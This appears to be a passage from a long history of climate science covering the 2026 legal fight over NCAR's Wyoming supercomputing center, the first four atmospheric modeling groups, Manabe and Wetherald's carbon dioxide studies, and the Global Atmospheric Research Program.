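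In November 2025 the White House budget office was already considering a "breakup" of NCAR in which other organizations would take over some of its facilities. On December 15 President Trump attacked Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, for refusing to release Tina Peters, a former county clerk serving a prison sentence for crimes related to the 2020 election. The next day, with no warning to NCAR or UCAR, the budget director, Russell Vought, announced on social media that the NSF would break up NCAR and that "any vital activities" would move elsewhere.

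On January 23, 2026, the NSF published a letter asking for ideas about NCAR's future, including a new operator for the Wyoming center, with answers due by March 13. The letter contained no criticism of UCAR's work. On February 12, a month before the deadline, an NSF official told NCAR that the agency "has decided to transfer stewardship" of the center. When UCAR's leaders asked an NSF program director for the reason, he replied, "Because NSF has said so." The likely new operator was the University of Wyoming.

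UCAR sued four federal agencies on March 16. On June 1, Judge R. Brooke Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the government from taking the Wyoming center from UCAR while the case continues. Jackson found that the NSF had probably acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, the legal standard for an unreasoned decision by a US agency. The NSF had given no explanation and had decided before reading the roughly 2,500 responses it had asked for.

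Jackson also saw evidence that the government was retaliating against Colorado. The budget office's plan predated the president's December outburst, which counts somewhat against retaliation, but the judge noted that nobody acted on the plan until the day after the outburst. Internal messages also mentioned UCAR's diversity programs and the use of its research to support climate policy, but the court gave these no weight because the NSF had never offered them as its reasons.

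By then, eight people had resigned from the laboratory that runs the computers and 25 more from other parts of UCAR, many of them citing the uncertainty. UCAR estimated that recruiting and training each replacement would take between six months and three years. Three days after the ruling, Waldman (2026) warned in *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* that the damage might already be done.

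The injunction covers only the Wyoming center. The NSF had also asked for views on transferring two research aircraft and redefining NCAR's research (Zhang, 2026, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*). In August the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, brought its own lawsuit against the closure, which it called "politically motivated" (Kusnetz, 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*). It argues that the administration has no authority to shut NCAR (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*). The group has also joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in suing for government records about the plan.

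UCAR then expanded its own case, citing an email that another lawsuit had brought to light (Booth, 2026, *New evidence shows Boulder climate lab was dismantled*). According to UCAR's amended complaint, a White House official wrote to several agencies on December 15 to arrange an urgent call that day and told them to bring "immediate actions" they could take regarding Colorado. UCAR wants the court to make its order permanent. Polis had halved Peters's sentence in May and ordered her release, but the government kept defending the transfer in court.

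### What the consortium could protect

UCAR, which manages NCAR, could sue the government because it is a university consortium. The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, which is part of a federal agency, could not have sued its own department. UCAR also had its own lawyers and board, and a contract that gave it a stake in the outcome.

It did not give UCAR a right to keep the work. UCAR holds the title to the Wyoming center, but its agreements allow the NSF to order a transfer, and an NSF grants officer can end all or part of the main agreement. The February letter barred UCAR and NCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without the agency's approval. UCAR won its injunction because the NSF broke rules that apply to every federal agency. Jackson accepted that the NSF might have reached the same decision properly, and an agency that gave plausible reasons and read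 the correspondence it received would be much harder to stop.

The universities also had different interests. The University of Wyoming, which stood to gain the supercomputers, filed a brief against the injunction.

Some of this weakness goes back to UCAR's 1964 decision to rely on the NSF alone for NCAR's regular operations. In 1958, most of the founders had thought it undesirable to get all their government money from one agency, but Roberts persuaded the board to do so. He argued that one agency with full responsibility would defend the center better than several with partial responsibility, and that a separate line in the NSF's budget would reduce competition with the universities for grants. This worked well for decades. Having several federal sponsors might not have helped much in 2025, since the president directs all of them. Only substantial money from states, foundations or other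 countries would have made NCAR less dependent on the White House. This also matters for plans to build shared computing for AI research.

Congress can still limit what the administration does, because it controls the NSF's budget. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a modest increase for the agency, while House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut. The two chambers had until December 11 to agree on funding. But a larger budget would protect NCAR only if Congress also required the NSF to spend part of it on keeping the center together.

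## The first four modeling groups: Princeton, UCLA, Boulder and Livermore

By the time NCAR began building a climate model in 1964, three other American groups already had one running. The largest was the Weather Bureau's modeling section near Washington, which became GFDL and moved to Princeton in 1968. The other two were at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. All of them came after an experiment that the meteorologist Norman Phillips ran in 1955 on the Institute for Advanced Study's computer in Princeton.

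### Phillips's experiment

The first computer forecasts covered only the region around North America. Charney's group held the weather at the edges of the map constant, so errors spread inward as a forecast went on. Phillips avoided this problem with a map that had no open edges, which he made by leaving out nearly all of the Earth's recognizable features (Easterbrook, *In memory of Norman Phillips*, 2019).

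Phillips's model covered a rectangle 10,000 kilometers from equator to pole and 6,000 kilometers from east to west. Air that left at the eastern edge came back in at the western edge, and walls closed off the north and south. The surface had no mountains or oceans, and the air had no moisture. The model had two layers of air, each with a grid of 17 by 16 points. A finer grid would not have fit in the computer's main memory, which held 1,024 numbers, because a single state of this atmosphere took up about 500.

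Phillips used no weather observations to start the run. He heated the southern half of the rectangle, cooled the northern half, and calculated how the air would respond. *Numerical Models*, Stone's lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes the run's two stages. In the first, Phillips began with still air at one temperature everywhere and moved forward a day at a time for 130 simulated days. Conditions did not vary from west to east, so no storms could form. Warm air rose in the south, cold air sank in the north, and the whole atmosphere slowly turned over in one large loop.

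Phillips then added small random disturbances and cut the time step to about two hours. The disturbances faded for five days. Then a single large wave grew, and for about 20 days the model's maps looked much like real weather maps. Like the Earth's atmosphere, the model had a jet stream, westerly surface winds in the middle latitudes, and three loops of rising and sinking air between equator and pole.

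The experiment also settled an old argument about what keeps the winds going. Heating and cooling store energy in the contrast between warm and cold air. In Phillips's run, storm-sized eddies released this energy by carrying warm air north and upward, then passed some of their motion to the jet stream. According to Stone, the atmosphere produced wind almost twice as efficiently with eddies as without them.

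Phillips took the strength of the heating, the friction and the way temperature changes with height from observations. Stone therefore calls the result a consistency calculation, which gives the winds that go with those conditions but does not explain the conditions. The run also broke down after 31 days, with what Phillips (1956), in *The general circulation of the atmosphere*, called "a large fictitious increase in energy."

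Von Neumann called a conference in Princeton in October 1955 to publicize the work. In his opening talk he divided prediction into three problems. A forecast for the next few days depends almost entirely on the starting observations. The average climate that a model settles into hardly depends on them, so a modeler could in principle make an "infinite forecast" of it. Predictions for the months in between depend on both the starting observations and the conditions that determine the average climate. Von Neumann expected these predictions to be the hardest, and they still are. He learned that year that he had cancer, and died in February 1957. Charney and Phillips left for MIT, and the Institute soon closed its meteorology project. The Weather Bureau's new section carried on the work.

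### Time steps and the cost of detail

Phillips, like the ENIAC team, had used simplified equations with the fast gravity waves taken out. The groups that followed wanted the full set, which meteorologists call the primitive equations. The simplified equations misrepresented how storms grow and mature, according to the German meteorologist Hinkelmann, in *Ein numerisches Experiment mit den primitiven Gleichungen* (1959). But the full equations brought the gravity waves back, and with them the rule that no wave may cross more than about one grid box in a single step:

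time step ≤ grid spacing ÷ speed of the fastest wave

The fastest gravity waves travel at about 300 meters per second. On a grid with points 250 kilometers apart, a time step can last at most 250,000 ÷ 300 = 833 seconds, or just under 14 minutes. A simulated year then takes about 38,000 steps, and the computer has to update every grid point at each step. If the modeler takes longer steps to save time, small errors grow at every step until the numbers are meaningless.

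Hinkelmann ran into this limit with points 300 kilometers apart. His calculation worked with 15-minute steps but became unstable with 30-minute steps, even though he had filtered out the fastest waves. Each 15-minute step took 45 seconds on an IBM 704 in Paris, so a one-day forecast took 72 minutes.

More detail therefore requires much more computation. Halving the distance between grid points quadruples the number of boxes and halves the longest safe time step, so simulating a year takes eight times as much computation. Doubling the number of layers too makes it sixteen times. Edwards reproduces GFDL's list of its computers, in which the 1974 machine is 3,000 times as powerful as the 1956 one. If the laboratory had used all of that increase for a finer grid, it could not quite have halved the spacing four times. Modelers also wanted longer runs and better physics, and had to choose between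 them. Computing power also did not rise steadily. In 1967 GFDL exchanged a computer rated at 200 on this scale for one rated at 80, and it waited two years for something faster.

### How Arakawa stopped the runs from blowing up

Shorter time steps did not fix the problem in Phillips's calculation. He and his colleagues first suspected rounding error, but the usual remedies for that did not help. The problem arose because the calculation produced waves too short for the grid to represent. Course notes from the University of Oklahoma call this nonlinear instability, to distinguish it from the instability caused by too long a time step.

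Phillips had 16 points around the planet. A wave needs at least two points, one for the crest and one for the trough, so the shortest wave that this grid can represent repeats eight times around the planet. The equations of motion multiply winds by winds, because moving air carries its own motion along with it. Multiplying two waves produces two new ones:

cos(6x) × cos(5x) = ½ cos(11x) + ½ cos(x)

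The new wave that repeats 11 times is too short for the grid to represent. At the 16 grid points, it has the same values as a wave that repeats 5 times, since 16 − 11 = 5. The computer therefore adds it to the 5-wave, one of the two waves that produced it. The next step can then start with a stronger 5-wave and add still more to it, and this can continue until the winds are unrealistically strong.

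The same illusion, called aliasing, appears whenever someone samples too coarsely. *Momentum Advection*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a satellite that passes over each place at the same time of day only once every 23 days. In its data, the daily cycle of tropical rain looks like a 23-day oscillation.

Akio Arakawa, a Japanese meteorologist, solved the problem after joining Yale Mintz's group at UCLA. Mintz had hired him to turn ideas into computer code, but Arakawa persuaded Mintz to wait until they had a numerically stable way to calculate the flow. The method Arakawa designed keeps the wind's total energy and its enstrophy constant when air merely moves around. Enstrophy is the square of the air's spin, added up over the grid.

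Keeping the energy constant prevents the winds from growing without limit, and keeping the enstrophy constant as well prevents energy from building up in the shortest waves, where such growth starts. For the same energy, a wave half as long has four times the enstrophy, so a large shift of energy toward short waves would raise the total enstrophy, which the scheme does not allow.

Some colleagues objected that nature does not keep enstrophy constant. Arakawa answered that he was not claiming it did, and only wanted the calculation to behave realistically, according to Weart's *Arakawa's Computation Device* (2003). This is a good answer because frictionless horizontal flow, which Charney's single equation described, does keep total energy and enstrophy constant, and the grid had introduced a false source of both. Once the calculation also keeps them constant, a modeler can add friction and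 heating separately.

Arakawa presented the scheme at conferences from 1962 but didn't publish it until 1966. By then the modelers, who were few and knew one another, were already using it. Other groups found their own ways to damp the false waves, and no single method became standard.

### The four groups

| Group | Leaders | Host | Computer | First model with the primitive equations | What became of it |
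|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL | Joseph Smagorinsky, Syukuro Manabe | US Weather Bureau | IBM 7030 "Stretch" | Nine levels, one hemisphere, 1963–65 | The laboratory still builds climate models |
| UCLA | Yale Mintz, Akio Arakawa | University department | Whatever time Mintz could get, later with IBM's help | Two levels, whole globe, 1963 | Other institutions copied and adapted it |
| NCAR | Akira Kasahara, Warren Washington | UCAR, with NSF money | Control Data 6600 from 1966 | Two layers, whole globe, published 1967 | NCAR replaced it in the late 1970s |
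| Livermore | Cecil "Chuck" Leith | Nuclear weapons laboratory | Livermore Automatic Research Calculator | Five levels, part of one hemisphere, 1961 | Leith stopped work on it in the mid-1960s |

Smagorinsky, who had worked on the ENIAC forecasts, took charge of the Weather Bureau's section in 1955. He saw his job as finishing what von Neumann and Charney had begun, a model of the whole atmosphere built on the primitive equations. After reading Manabe's papers in a Japanese journal, Smagorinsky invited him to join in the late 1950s. He gave Manabe the model to develop and a large staff of programmers, which let him concentrate on the physics. Manabe spent many hours in the library researching questions such as how different soils absorb water.

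Their 1965 model had no continents, only a uniform damp surface that exchanged moisture with the air but couldn't store heat. It still produced a stratosphere, rising air and light winds near the equator, and a belt of deserts farther north, but many details were wrong. Smagorinsky had hired an oceanographer, Kirk Bryan, in 1961 because he expected that a realistic climate model would need a moving ocean. Manabe and Bryan published the first joint model of air and ocean in 1969, using a highly simplified map, and a more realistic model in 1975.

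Mintz had far less to work with. In the early 1950s he had students feeding weather data on paper tape into UCLA's first computer. According to the American Institute of Physics, some colleagues grumbled that his plans were too ambitious for one junior professor. Mintz never learned to program, and Arakawa wrote all the code for their first model. It had real coastlines and mountains, which left enough computer time for only two levels of air, while GFDL's model had nine levels and no geography. Arakawa went back to Japan in 1963, but Mintz persuaded him to return for good in 1965. Together they built a finer version that became the most widely copied model of its time.

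Kasahara and Washington began at NCAR by studying the other three models. They returned to Richardson's 1922 method and, like him, used height instead of pressure as the vertical coordinate, which made mountains easier to represent. Their first model had two layers. The second, finished around 1970, normally had six, but users could choose up to 24, with much finer spacing over a limited area. They put much of their effort into finding errors in the calculation itself.

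Leith was a physicist at Livermore, where Edward Teller had approved the project. He wrote the program in Stockholm in the summer of 1960, working from the manual for a computer that was then the fastest in the world and had not yet been delivered to Livermore. His model was running by 1961, before those of UCLA and NCAR. To suppress small waves, he made the model's air artificially thick, which caused serious problems and led him to study turbulence. By about 1963 he was showing other scientists an animated film of the model's weather, which impressed them. He published a description of the model in 1965, and in 1968 he moved to NCAR, where he helped with other climate models.

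### Why UCLA's model spread and Leith's did not

Leith had the fastest computer and an early start, yet hardly anyone built on his model. Late publication can't be the whole explanation, because Arakawa's scheme spread even though he also took about four years to publish it. Leith gave talks about his model, so other modelers knew it existed.

A talk or a film could show that a model worked, but it did not enable anyone else to run one. Phillips remembered the early modelers as "a secret code society," whose programs were an art passed from master to apprentice. Edwards notes in *The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory* that Leith worked mostly alone and wrote his own code. Leith had written it for one unusual machine and had no graduate students to take it elsewhere. When he lost interest, nobody was left to maintain it.

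UCLA was a teaching department, and its graduates took the model with them to their next jobs. Visitors from abroad also spent time there. IBM's scientific computing department in San Jose wrote a manual for the model in 1969, so people outside the group had instructions. Until the 1980s UCLA also concentrated on improving its models and left most experiments to others, which gave it less reason to keep the code to itself. Edwards, in *The UCLA Dept. of Meteorology*, follows the copies:

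- **RAND Corporation:** Lawrence Gates, a UCLA graduate, took the model there around 1970 and used it for the Pentagon's climate studies. RAND's version later went to Oregon State University.
- **NASA:** The Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York adopted a later version in 1972, and two other NASA laboratories followed.
- **US Navy:** In the 1970s the Navy's forecasting centers in Monterey, California, took a 12-level version, which grew into a working forecast system.
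- **Japan:** The Meteorological Research Institute in Tsukuba received that version as well.

At the Goddard Institute, James Hansen's group combined Arakawa's method with radiation equations that Hansen had first worked out for Venus. Hansen did not have full-time use of a supercomputer, so the group used grid boxes up to 1,000 kilometers wide. Referees criticized the coarse grid for years, since only about a dozen boxes covered the mainland United States. But Arakawa's method kept the winds realistic even at that scale. The model also ran about ten times as fast as some rival models, so the group could repeat an experiment many times and change one thing at a time.

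The UK's Meteorological Office also built a GCM in the early 1960s. Edwards, in *Establishment of Atmospheric General Circulation Modeling*, suggests that it is almost unknown because its builders described most of it only in internal memos. Yet the modeling section survived and grew into the Hadley Centre, now one of the world's leading climate modeling groups. A permanent staff kept the work going without much publication, whereas Leith's project had neither a team nor students.

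Code also moved between groups. In the early 1970s two Australians, William Bourke and Barrie Hunt, worked out a new method while visiting GFDL. It describes the winds as a sum of smooth waves over the whole globe, which avoids the problem of grid lines crowding together at the poles. Bourke used the method to build a model in Melbourne, and GFDL then imported a copy. Another member of the Melbourne team took the model to Boulder on a long visit, and it became the first version of NCAR's Community Climate Model. NCAR intended this model for its member universities as well as its own staff, and starting with the second version, in 1981, it published user manuals and documentation for every part.

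According to Edwards, almost every new group started with some or all of another group's model. A shared programming language, Fortran, made this easier. Borrowing saved years of work, but models from different laboratories could then contain the same mistakes.

### The scientists from Tokyo

Three of the four groups depended on meteorologists from the University of Tokyo. Manabe, Arakawa and Kasahara had all studied there after the war, when Japan had few positions for young scientists. Yoshio Kurihara and Kikuro Miyakoda followed a similar path to GFDL, where Kurihara designed the global grid that the lab used through the 1970s and Miyakoda led its research on how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

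The Americans had money, computers and a plan, but few people who could do this kind of mathematics, so Smagorinsky and Mintz recruited abroad. Japan's weak job market made it easier to hire scientists there. Japan lost most of the benefit of their work, though it regained some in the 1970s, when Tsukuba received the UCLA model that Arakawa had helped build.

### The carbon dioxide calculation of 1967

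None of the groups set out to study global warming. When Mintz listed possible uses for the UCLA model in 1965, he included long-range forecasts and artificial control of the climate but not the greenhouse effect. Manabe became interested in carbon dioxide because it affects the heat balance of today's atmosphere, which he had to get right. His first task at the laboratory had been to work on the part of the model that calculates radiation, and he tested it on a single column of air representing the global average.

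A strange result from the German meteorologist Fritz Möller led Manabe to apply this column to climate change. In 1963 Möller calculated how extra carbon dioxide would change the heat budget at the Earth's surface, and found that the answer varied widely with his assumptions. He concluded that the carbon dioxide theory of climate "becomes very questionable," as Mitchell recalls in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*. Möller visited Manabe and described the problem, and Manabe worked on it with his colleague Richard Wetherald.

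Their calculation repeated a few steps:

1. Work out how much sunlight and infrared radiation each layer of the column absorbs and gives off, given its water vapor, carbon dioxide and ozone, and adjust the temperatures to match.
2. Wherever the air cools with height by more than 6.5 degrees per kilometer, bring it back to that rate. This stands in for convection, the warm air that rises and carries heat upward.
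3. Reset the water vapor so that the relative humidity, the amount of vapor as a share of the most the air can hold, stays the same at each height.
4. Continue until the column sends as much energy to space as it takes in from the Sun.

Manabe and Wetherald calculated the surface temperature with carbon dioxide at 300 parts per million and again at 600. With average cloud cover, the doubling warmed the surface by 2.36 degrees. Their paper, *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967), summarized this as about 2 degrees.

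The second step removed the wild swings in Möller's results. Möller had looked only at the surface, as if it could heat up while the air above stayed the same. But the two exchange heat so readily that they warm together, by an amount that depends mainly on the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere, where heat escapes to space.

The third step changed the warming estimate the most. Doubling carbon dioxide warms the surface by 1.33 degrees if the amount of water vapor stays fixed, but by nearly twice that if relative humidity stays fixed, because the vapor then increases with temperature. Manabe and Wetherald defended holding relative humidity fixed by pointing out that it changes little between summer and winter, even though temperature changes a lot. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022) report in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* that later models and observations have supported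 the assumption. Two of the three work at GFDL, Manabe's old laboratory, but the evidence they cite comes from many places.

Each ingredient of Manabe and Wetherald's calculation had appeared in print before. Hulburt had included convection in 1931, but with crude data on radiation. Callendar and Plass had better radiation data but neglected convection. Möller had let the water vapor change but looked only at the surface. Manabe and Wetherald were the first to combine all the ingredients. Their laboratory needed a correct treatment of radiation for its larger model and could pay someone to spend years on it.

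Adding carbon dioxide to the column also warmed the lower atmosphere but cooled the stratosphere, a result nobody had been looking for. The stratosphere cooled because the extra carbon dioxide there gives off more heat to space. A brighter Sun would instead warm both layers. Satellites and weather balloons have since measured the stratospheric cooling, though part of it comes from ozone loss.

The paper's estimate for clear skies, 2.92 degrees, was partly lucky. It is very close to today's central estimate of 3, but the calculation left out melting snow and changes in clouds, which add to the warming. Jeevanjee and colleagues note that errors in the radiation calculation happened to make up for this. It was still the first estimate that experts found convincing. The geochemist Wallace Broecker said that it persuaded him global warming was "a thing to worry about." In a 2015 poll, climate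 experts named the paper the most influential in their field, and Manabe shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics largely for this early work.

### The three-dimensional result of 1975

A single-column model has no winds, seasons or poles. In 1975, Manabe and Wetherald published the first experiment that doubled carbon dioxide in a GCM. To save computer time, they simulated only a slice of the globe, with a simplified arrangement of land and sea. Their model's ocean was a wet surface that carried no heat, and its clouds did not change.

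The surface warmed by 2.93 degrees on average. This was more than in the single-column model, mainly because snow and ice retreated and the darker ground absorbed more sunlight. For the same reason, the warming was much stronger toward the pole than in the tropics. Rain and snowfall also increased. This time the model calculated water vapor, and relative humidity changed little, which supported the 1967 assumption that it would stay constant.

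This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same two scientists made both calculations in the same laboratory, with much of the same physics. Both calculations held clouds fixed as the climate warmed, although clouds were the largest unknown. In 1979, the Charney panel used Manabe's results as one of the two main sources for its estimate.

### Money, time and exchange

The 1975 experiment came 20 years after the Weather Bureau set up its section. For most of that time the models had little practical use. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1965 that the best of them produced atmospheres with "some resemblance to observation," and that better ones would need computers ten to a hundred times as powerful. The Weather Bureau kept paying for Manabe's staff and ever larger computers when many sponsors would have stopped, and it set no deadline for a forecast of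 global warming or any other result.

The sponsors were also patient because weather forecasting, which used many of the same methods, was slowly becoming useful, and because Cold War money went to almost anything that involved computers or geophysics. Their patience had limits, and Mintz often had to scramble for computer time. He still agreed to let Arakawa work on the mathematics before they wrote a model, and that work produced the method that other groups wanted most.

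Leith's case suggests that money and a fast computer weren't enough to make a modeling group last. Livermore gave him both, and the freedom to do as he liked, but he left behind only a film and one published account. The groups that lasted had people who could take over from one another, as Manabe did when Smagorinsky turned to planning GARP in the mid-1960s. These groups competed to build the best model, but they also hired one another's scientists and welcomed visitors who took the code home.

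Historians know most about the groups that survived, which makes it harder to say which conditions mattered. Edwards asks whether other early modeling efforts have since been forgotten. If some of them had steady funding and were open to outsiders but still failed, these conditions would seem less decisive than they do from the histories of GFDL and UCLA.

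## The Global Atmospheric Research Program, 1961 to 1982

By the mid-1960s several groups could simulate the whole atmosphere, but there were too few weather stations over the oceans, in the tropics and in the southern hemisphere to observe all of it. No country could fill those gaps alone. The Global Atmospheric Research Program (GARP), which ran from 1967 to 1982 after six years of negotiation, filled many of them for limited periods with ships, aircraft and satellites from dozens of countries.

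### Kennedy's speech

Early in 1961 President Kennedy wanted space projects on which the United States could cooperate with other nations, above all the Soviet Union. Bruno Rossi, a physicist who advised the White House, asked Jule Charney for ideas. Charney called Thomas Malone, an insurance company's research director, who had edited the 1951 *Compendium of Meteorology*. Heymann (2025), in *Science diplomacy and politics*, reconstructs what happened next, using Charney's and Malone's recollections and several hundred letters that the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin left in a basement at Stockholm University. Heymann warns that the recollections may contain errors and that these sources may not give enough credit to the many other people involved.

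According to Malone, Rossi became interested when the talk turned to human influence on weather and climate, deliberate or accidental. Charney and Malone then proposed a joint study of the world's weather, which would improve forecasts and help show whether anyone could modify the weather on a large scale. Few meteorologists seriously believed in weather control, but it appealed to politicians. The White House planned to offer the project to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at the Vienna summit that June. The summit went badly, and by September the Berlin Wall was up and the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons again.

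Kennedy still needed proposals for a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, and Malone argued for the project to a group that included State Department and CIA officials. On September 25, 1961, Kennedy called for a ban on nuclear tests, the peaceful use of space, and "cooperative efforts between all nations in weather prediction and eventually in weather control."

In December the General Assembly passed Resolution 1721, which asked the WMO to study how to advance atmospheric science and improve forecasting. The mandate included climate from the start. A single clause on atmospheric science covered both the forces that affect climate and the possibility of large-scale weather modification.

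The WMO gave the study to Harry Wexler, the Weather Bureau official who had found money for Keeling's instruments, and Viktor Bugaev, his Soviet counterpart. In June 1962 they proposed a World Weather Watch, a permanent system for national weather services to share observations over common telecommunication lines. A few world centers would process the data for everyone, so that each service would not have to repeat the work. According to Rasmussen's *International Cooperation in Meteorology*, the WMO's members approved the idea in April 1963 and adopted a full plan in 1967. Each country owned and ran its own part of the system.

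In a paper he circulated by April 1962, Charney argued that adding ordinary weather stations and ships could never cover the globe. He proposed five to ten years of work on new instruments for satellites, balloons and buoys, followed by a few weeks or months in which scientists would measure the entire atmosphere once or twice a day. Modelers would then use the results to improve their models and test longer forecasts.

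Malone wanted university and academy scientists to plan this research, not only the government weather services that made up the WMO. He lobbied in Washington for a second resolution, and in December 1962 the General Assembly invited ICSU to develop a research program alongside the WMO's.

### The struggle over committees

ICSU was a federation of scientific unions, which were made up of associations and, below them, commissions. Several of these bodies wanted the program. The head of the British Meteorological Office thought the program should belong to the WMO alone. In August 1963 the geophysicists' union rejected Malone's proposal for a special committee. ICSU then created a committee on which four unions and five associations could have seats, and made Bolin its chairman.

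Bolin, who later became the first chairman of the IPCC, thought such a large committee could not plan anything ambitious. He wrote to Norman Phillips that it was "principally wrong to start at the top." At a meeting in Florence in May 1964, he persuaded the committee to endorse the American plan, the only detailed one it had received. He also persuaded it to dissolve itself and let a working group under ICSU's space research committee take over. Joseph Kaplan, the president of the geophysicists' union, objected, and a month later ICSU put the work under his union instead. But Kaplan and ICSU's president let Bolin help choose a small group of members, including two Soviet scientists. Bolin had consulted one of them in Moscow that spring.

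The British meteorologist Reginald Sutcliffe, who wanted to encourage atmospheric science more broadly, complained that this handed the program to "a few dynamicists chosen on an individual basis." His complaint had merit, since the US National Academy of Sciences had also considered atmospheric chemistry and the upper atmosphere in its 1963 proposals, and GARP left most of that out. But the small group finished its plan. It met only three times in three years, while working groups led by Charney and Bolin did the scientific planning. About 70 scientists reviewed the plan near Stockholm in the summer of 1967. That October, the WMO and ICSU agreed to launch GARP, with Sutcliffe now in favor.

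### Who decided and who paid

The two sponsors put GARP under a Joint Organizing Committee of twelve scientists, with Bolin as chairman and Robert Stewart of Canada as vice chairman. The United States and the Soviet Union had two members each, and Australia, Britain, France, India, Japan and West Germany had one each. The members included GFDL's Joseph Smagorinsky and Fritz Möller, whose puzzling result had set Manabe to work on carbon dioxide. Ogura, the Japanese member, explained in a report on the first meeting, *GARP組織委員会第一回会合報告* (1968), that the committee made recommendations on every GARP proposal and that work could begin once the WMO and ICSU approved. Governments could therefore refuse a plan through the WMO, but scientists wrote the plans. Robert White, who had led the US delegation to the WMO, later praised the committee's "great independence and freedom."

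The committee could not pay for experiments. ICSU often pays for planning a program but leaves others to pay for the research. For GARP, countries supplied their own ships, aircraft and crews, and lent staff to run the experiments. GARP had no common budget, so its total cost is hard to establish.

Much of the money went to things governments were buying anyway. The Executive Office of the President's *World Weather Program Plan for Fiscal Years 1980 and 1981* (1980) lists about $122 million for American weather satellites in 1981 as indirect support, meaning money the government would have spent without any international program. The WMO had an aid fund for equipment and training in countries that could not afford their share of the World Weather Watch. Members gave the fund $45.3 million between 1968 and 1978, including $16 million from the United States.

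This arrangement protected GARP from a single budget decision like the one that nearly ended Keeling's measurements, but it also made the organizers depend on promises they could not enforce.

### Why forecasts needed data from the whole globe

A forecast can go wrong because the model is wrong or because the starting weather map is wrong. Charney led a panel that studied the effect of errors in the starting map, using the Smagorinsky, Leith, and Mintz-Arakawa models described above. Modelers ran a simulation twice, with a tiny difference at the start, and measured how quickly the two runs diverged.

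The models differed in how their errors grew. Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024) trace the famous figure, a doubling of the error every five days, to the model of Mintz and Arakawa. In *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, Warren Washington recalls showing Charney a similar test in which the difference between two runs stopped growing after about three weeks. By then the runs differed about as much as two weather maps picked at random from the same season. That is the upper limit on the error, so a forecast that far ahead would be worthless.

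Suppose the error starts at one eighth of the ceiling and doubles every five days. The middle column shows what happens, and the last column shows the same forecast with half the starting error:

| Day | Error, starting at 1/8 of the ceiling | Error, starting at 1/16 of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 15 | Ceiling, no skill left | 1/2 |
| 20 | | Ceiling, no skill left |

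The general rule is:

days until skill is gone = doubling time × log₂(ceiling ÷ starting error)

Halving the error in the starting conditions lets forecasters predict five days further ahead, even with the same model. Halving it again adds only five more days, so the easiest reductions matter most. In the 1960s, these were over the oceans and the tropics, where forecasters often had to guess the starting conditions. Better data from Europe alone would not have given Europe a two-week forecast, because weather from unobserved regions would have reached it, or disturbed the winds around it, long before the two weeks were over.

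Charney's panel concluded in 1966 that the limit of weather prediction was "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer" (quoted in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*). Forecasters at the time could predict only three to five days ahead, according to Legg (2011) in *Global Atmospheric Research Program (GARP) Records*.

The five-day doubling time turned out to be optimistic. Lorenz (1975), an MIT meteorologist and pioneer of chaos theory, reported that newer models generally indicated two to four days. With a doubling time of three days, the forecast in the example would fail after nine days instead of 15, and halving the starting error would add only three days.

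Lorenz had also found a deeper problem in 1969. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large storms. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains what this does to a forecast that is good for seven days. If a finer grid captures features half as large, and errors in those features grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only half of seven days. The next halving gains a quarter, and so on:

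7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even a perfect grid would then only double the original range. This weakened the case for ever finer detail, but not the case for filling the large gaps over the oceans. The exact limit is still disputed. San Diego State University's summary of the work by Shen and colleagues describes the two-week limit as a hypothesis and says some kinds of weather may be predictable for longer.

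### The Atlantic experiment of 1974

GARP's planners also needed to know how tropical thunderclouds carry heat and moisture upward. Modelers had to parameterize these clouds but had few measurements to work from.

The planners first chose the western Pacific around the Marshall Islands, which had many active storms and, they hoped, little interference from monsoons. In March 1970 a conference in Brussels moved the experiment to the Atlantic. Its report said only that the Pacific site would probably not get enough international support. *Relocation of GATE from the Pacific to the Atlantic* (Zhang, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) published a memorandum from Charney's papers that explained why. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had refused to let ships or aircraft use the Marshall Islands as a base, and this refusal would have made a Pacific experiment far more expensive.

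Conway (2010) points out in *The World According to GARP* that the American military wanted global forecasts for its own use. The military still would not share the islands. Japan withdrew after the move and proposed a separate experiment in the East China Sea, which became part of GARP.

The GARP Atlantic Tropical Experiment (GATE) ran from June to September 1974 from a base in Dakar, Senegal. More than 5,000 people from 72 countries took part, with 39 ships, 13 aircraft, six satellites and over 1,000 weather stations on land. Ships off West Africa formed one hexagon inside another. Those in the outer hexagon measured whole clusters of clouds and those in the inner hexagon measured smaller groups within them, while aircraft and radars on four ships examined individual clouds. Stations and ships across the Atlantic tracked the large waves in the wind that organize the clusters.

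An American directed the science, with a Soviet deputy. Each day the project office planned operations around the weather, and every country's ships and aircraft followed the plan. Every scientist in the world could use the data, and ICSU estimates that they produced more than a thousand papers. The new site had the monsoon influence that the planners had wanted to avoid. This influence did not spoil the experiment, but scientists had to wait another 18 years for a large campaign in the western Pacific, which had fewer ships and aircraft.

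### The global experiment of 1978 and 1979

The observation of the entire atmosphere that Charney had proposed in 1962 ran from December 1978 to November 1979. Nearly all the WMO's 147 members contributed through their ordinary weather services, and about 67 countries provided something extra. Measurements were most intensive during two special periods, in early and mid-1979. The figures below come from the Executive Office's plan, except the number of buoys, which comes from WMO (1979).

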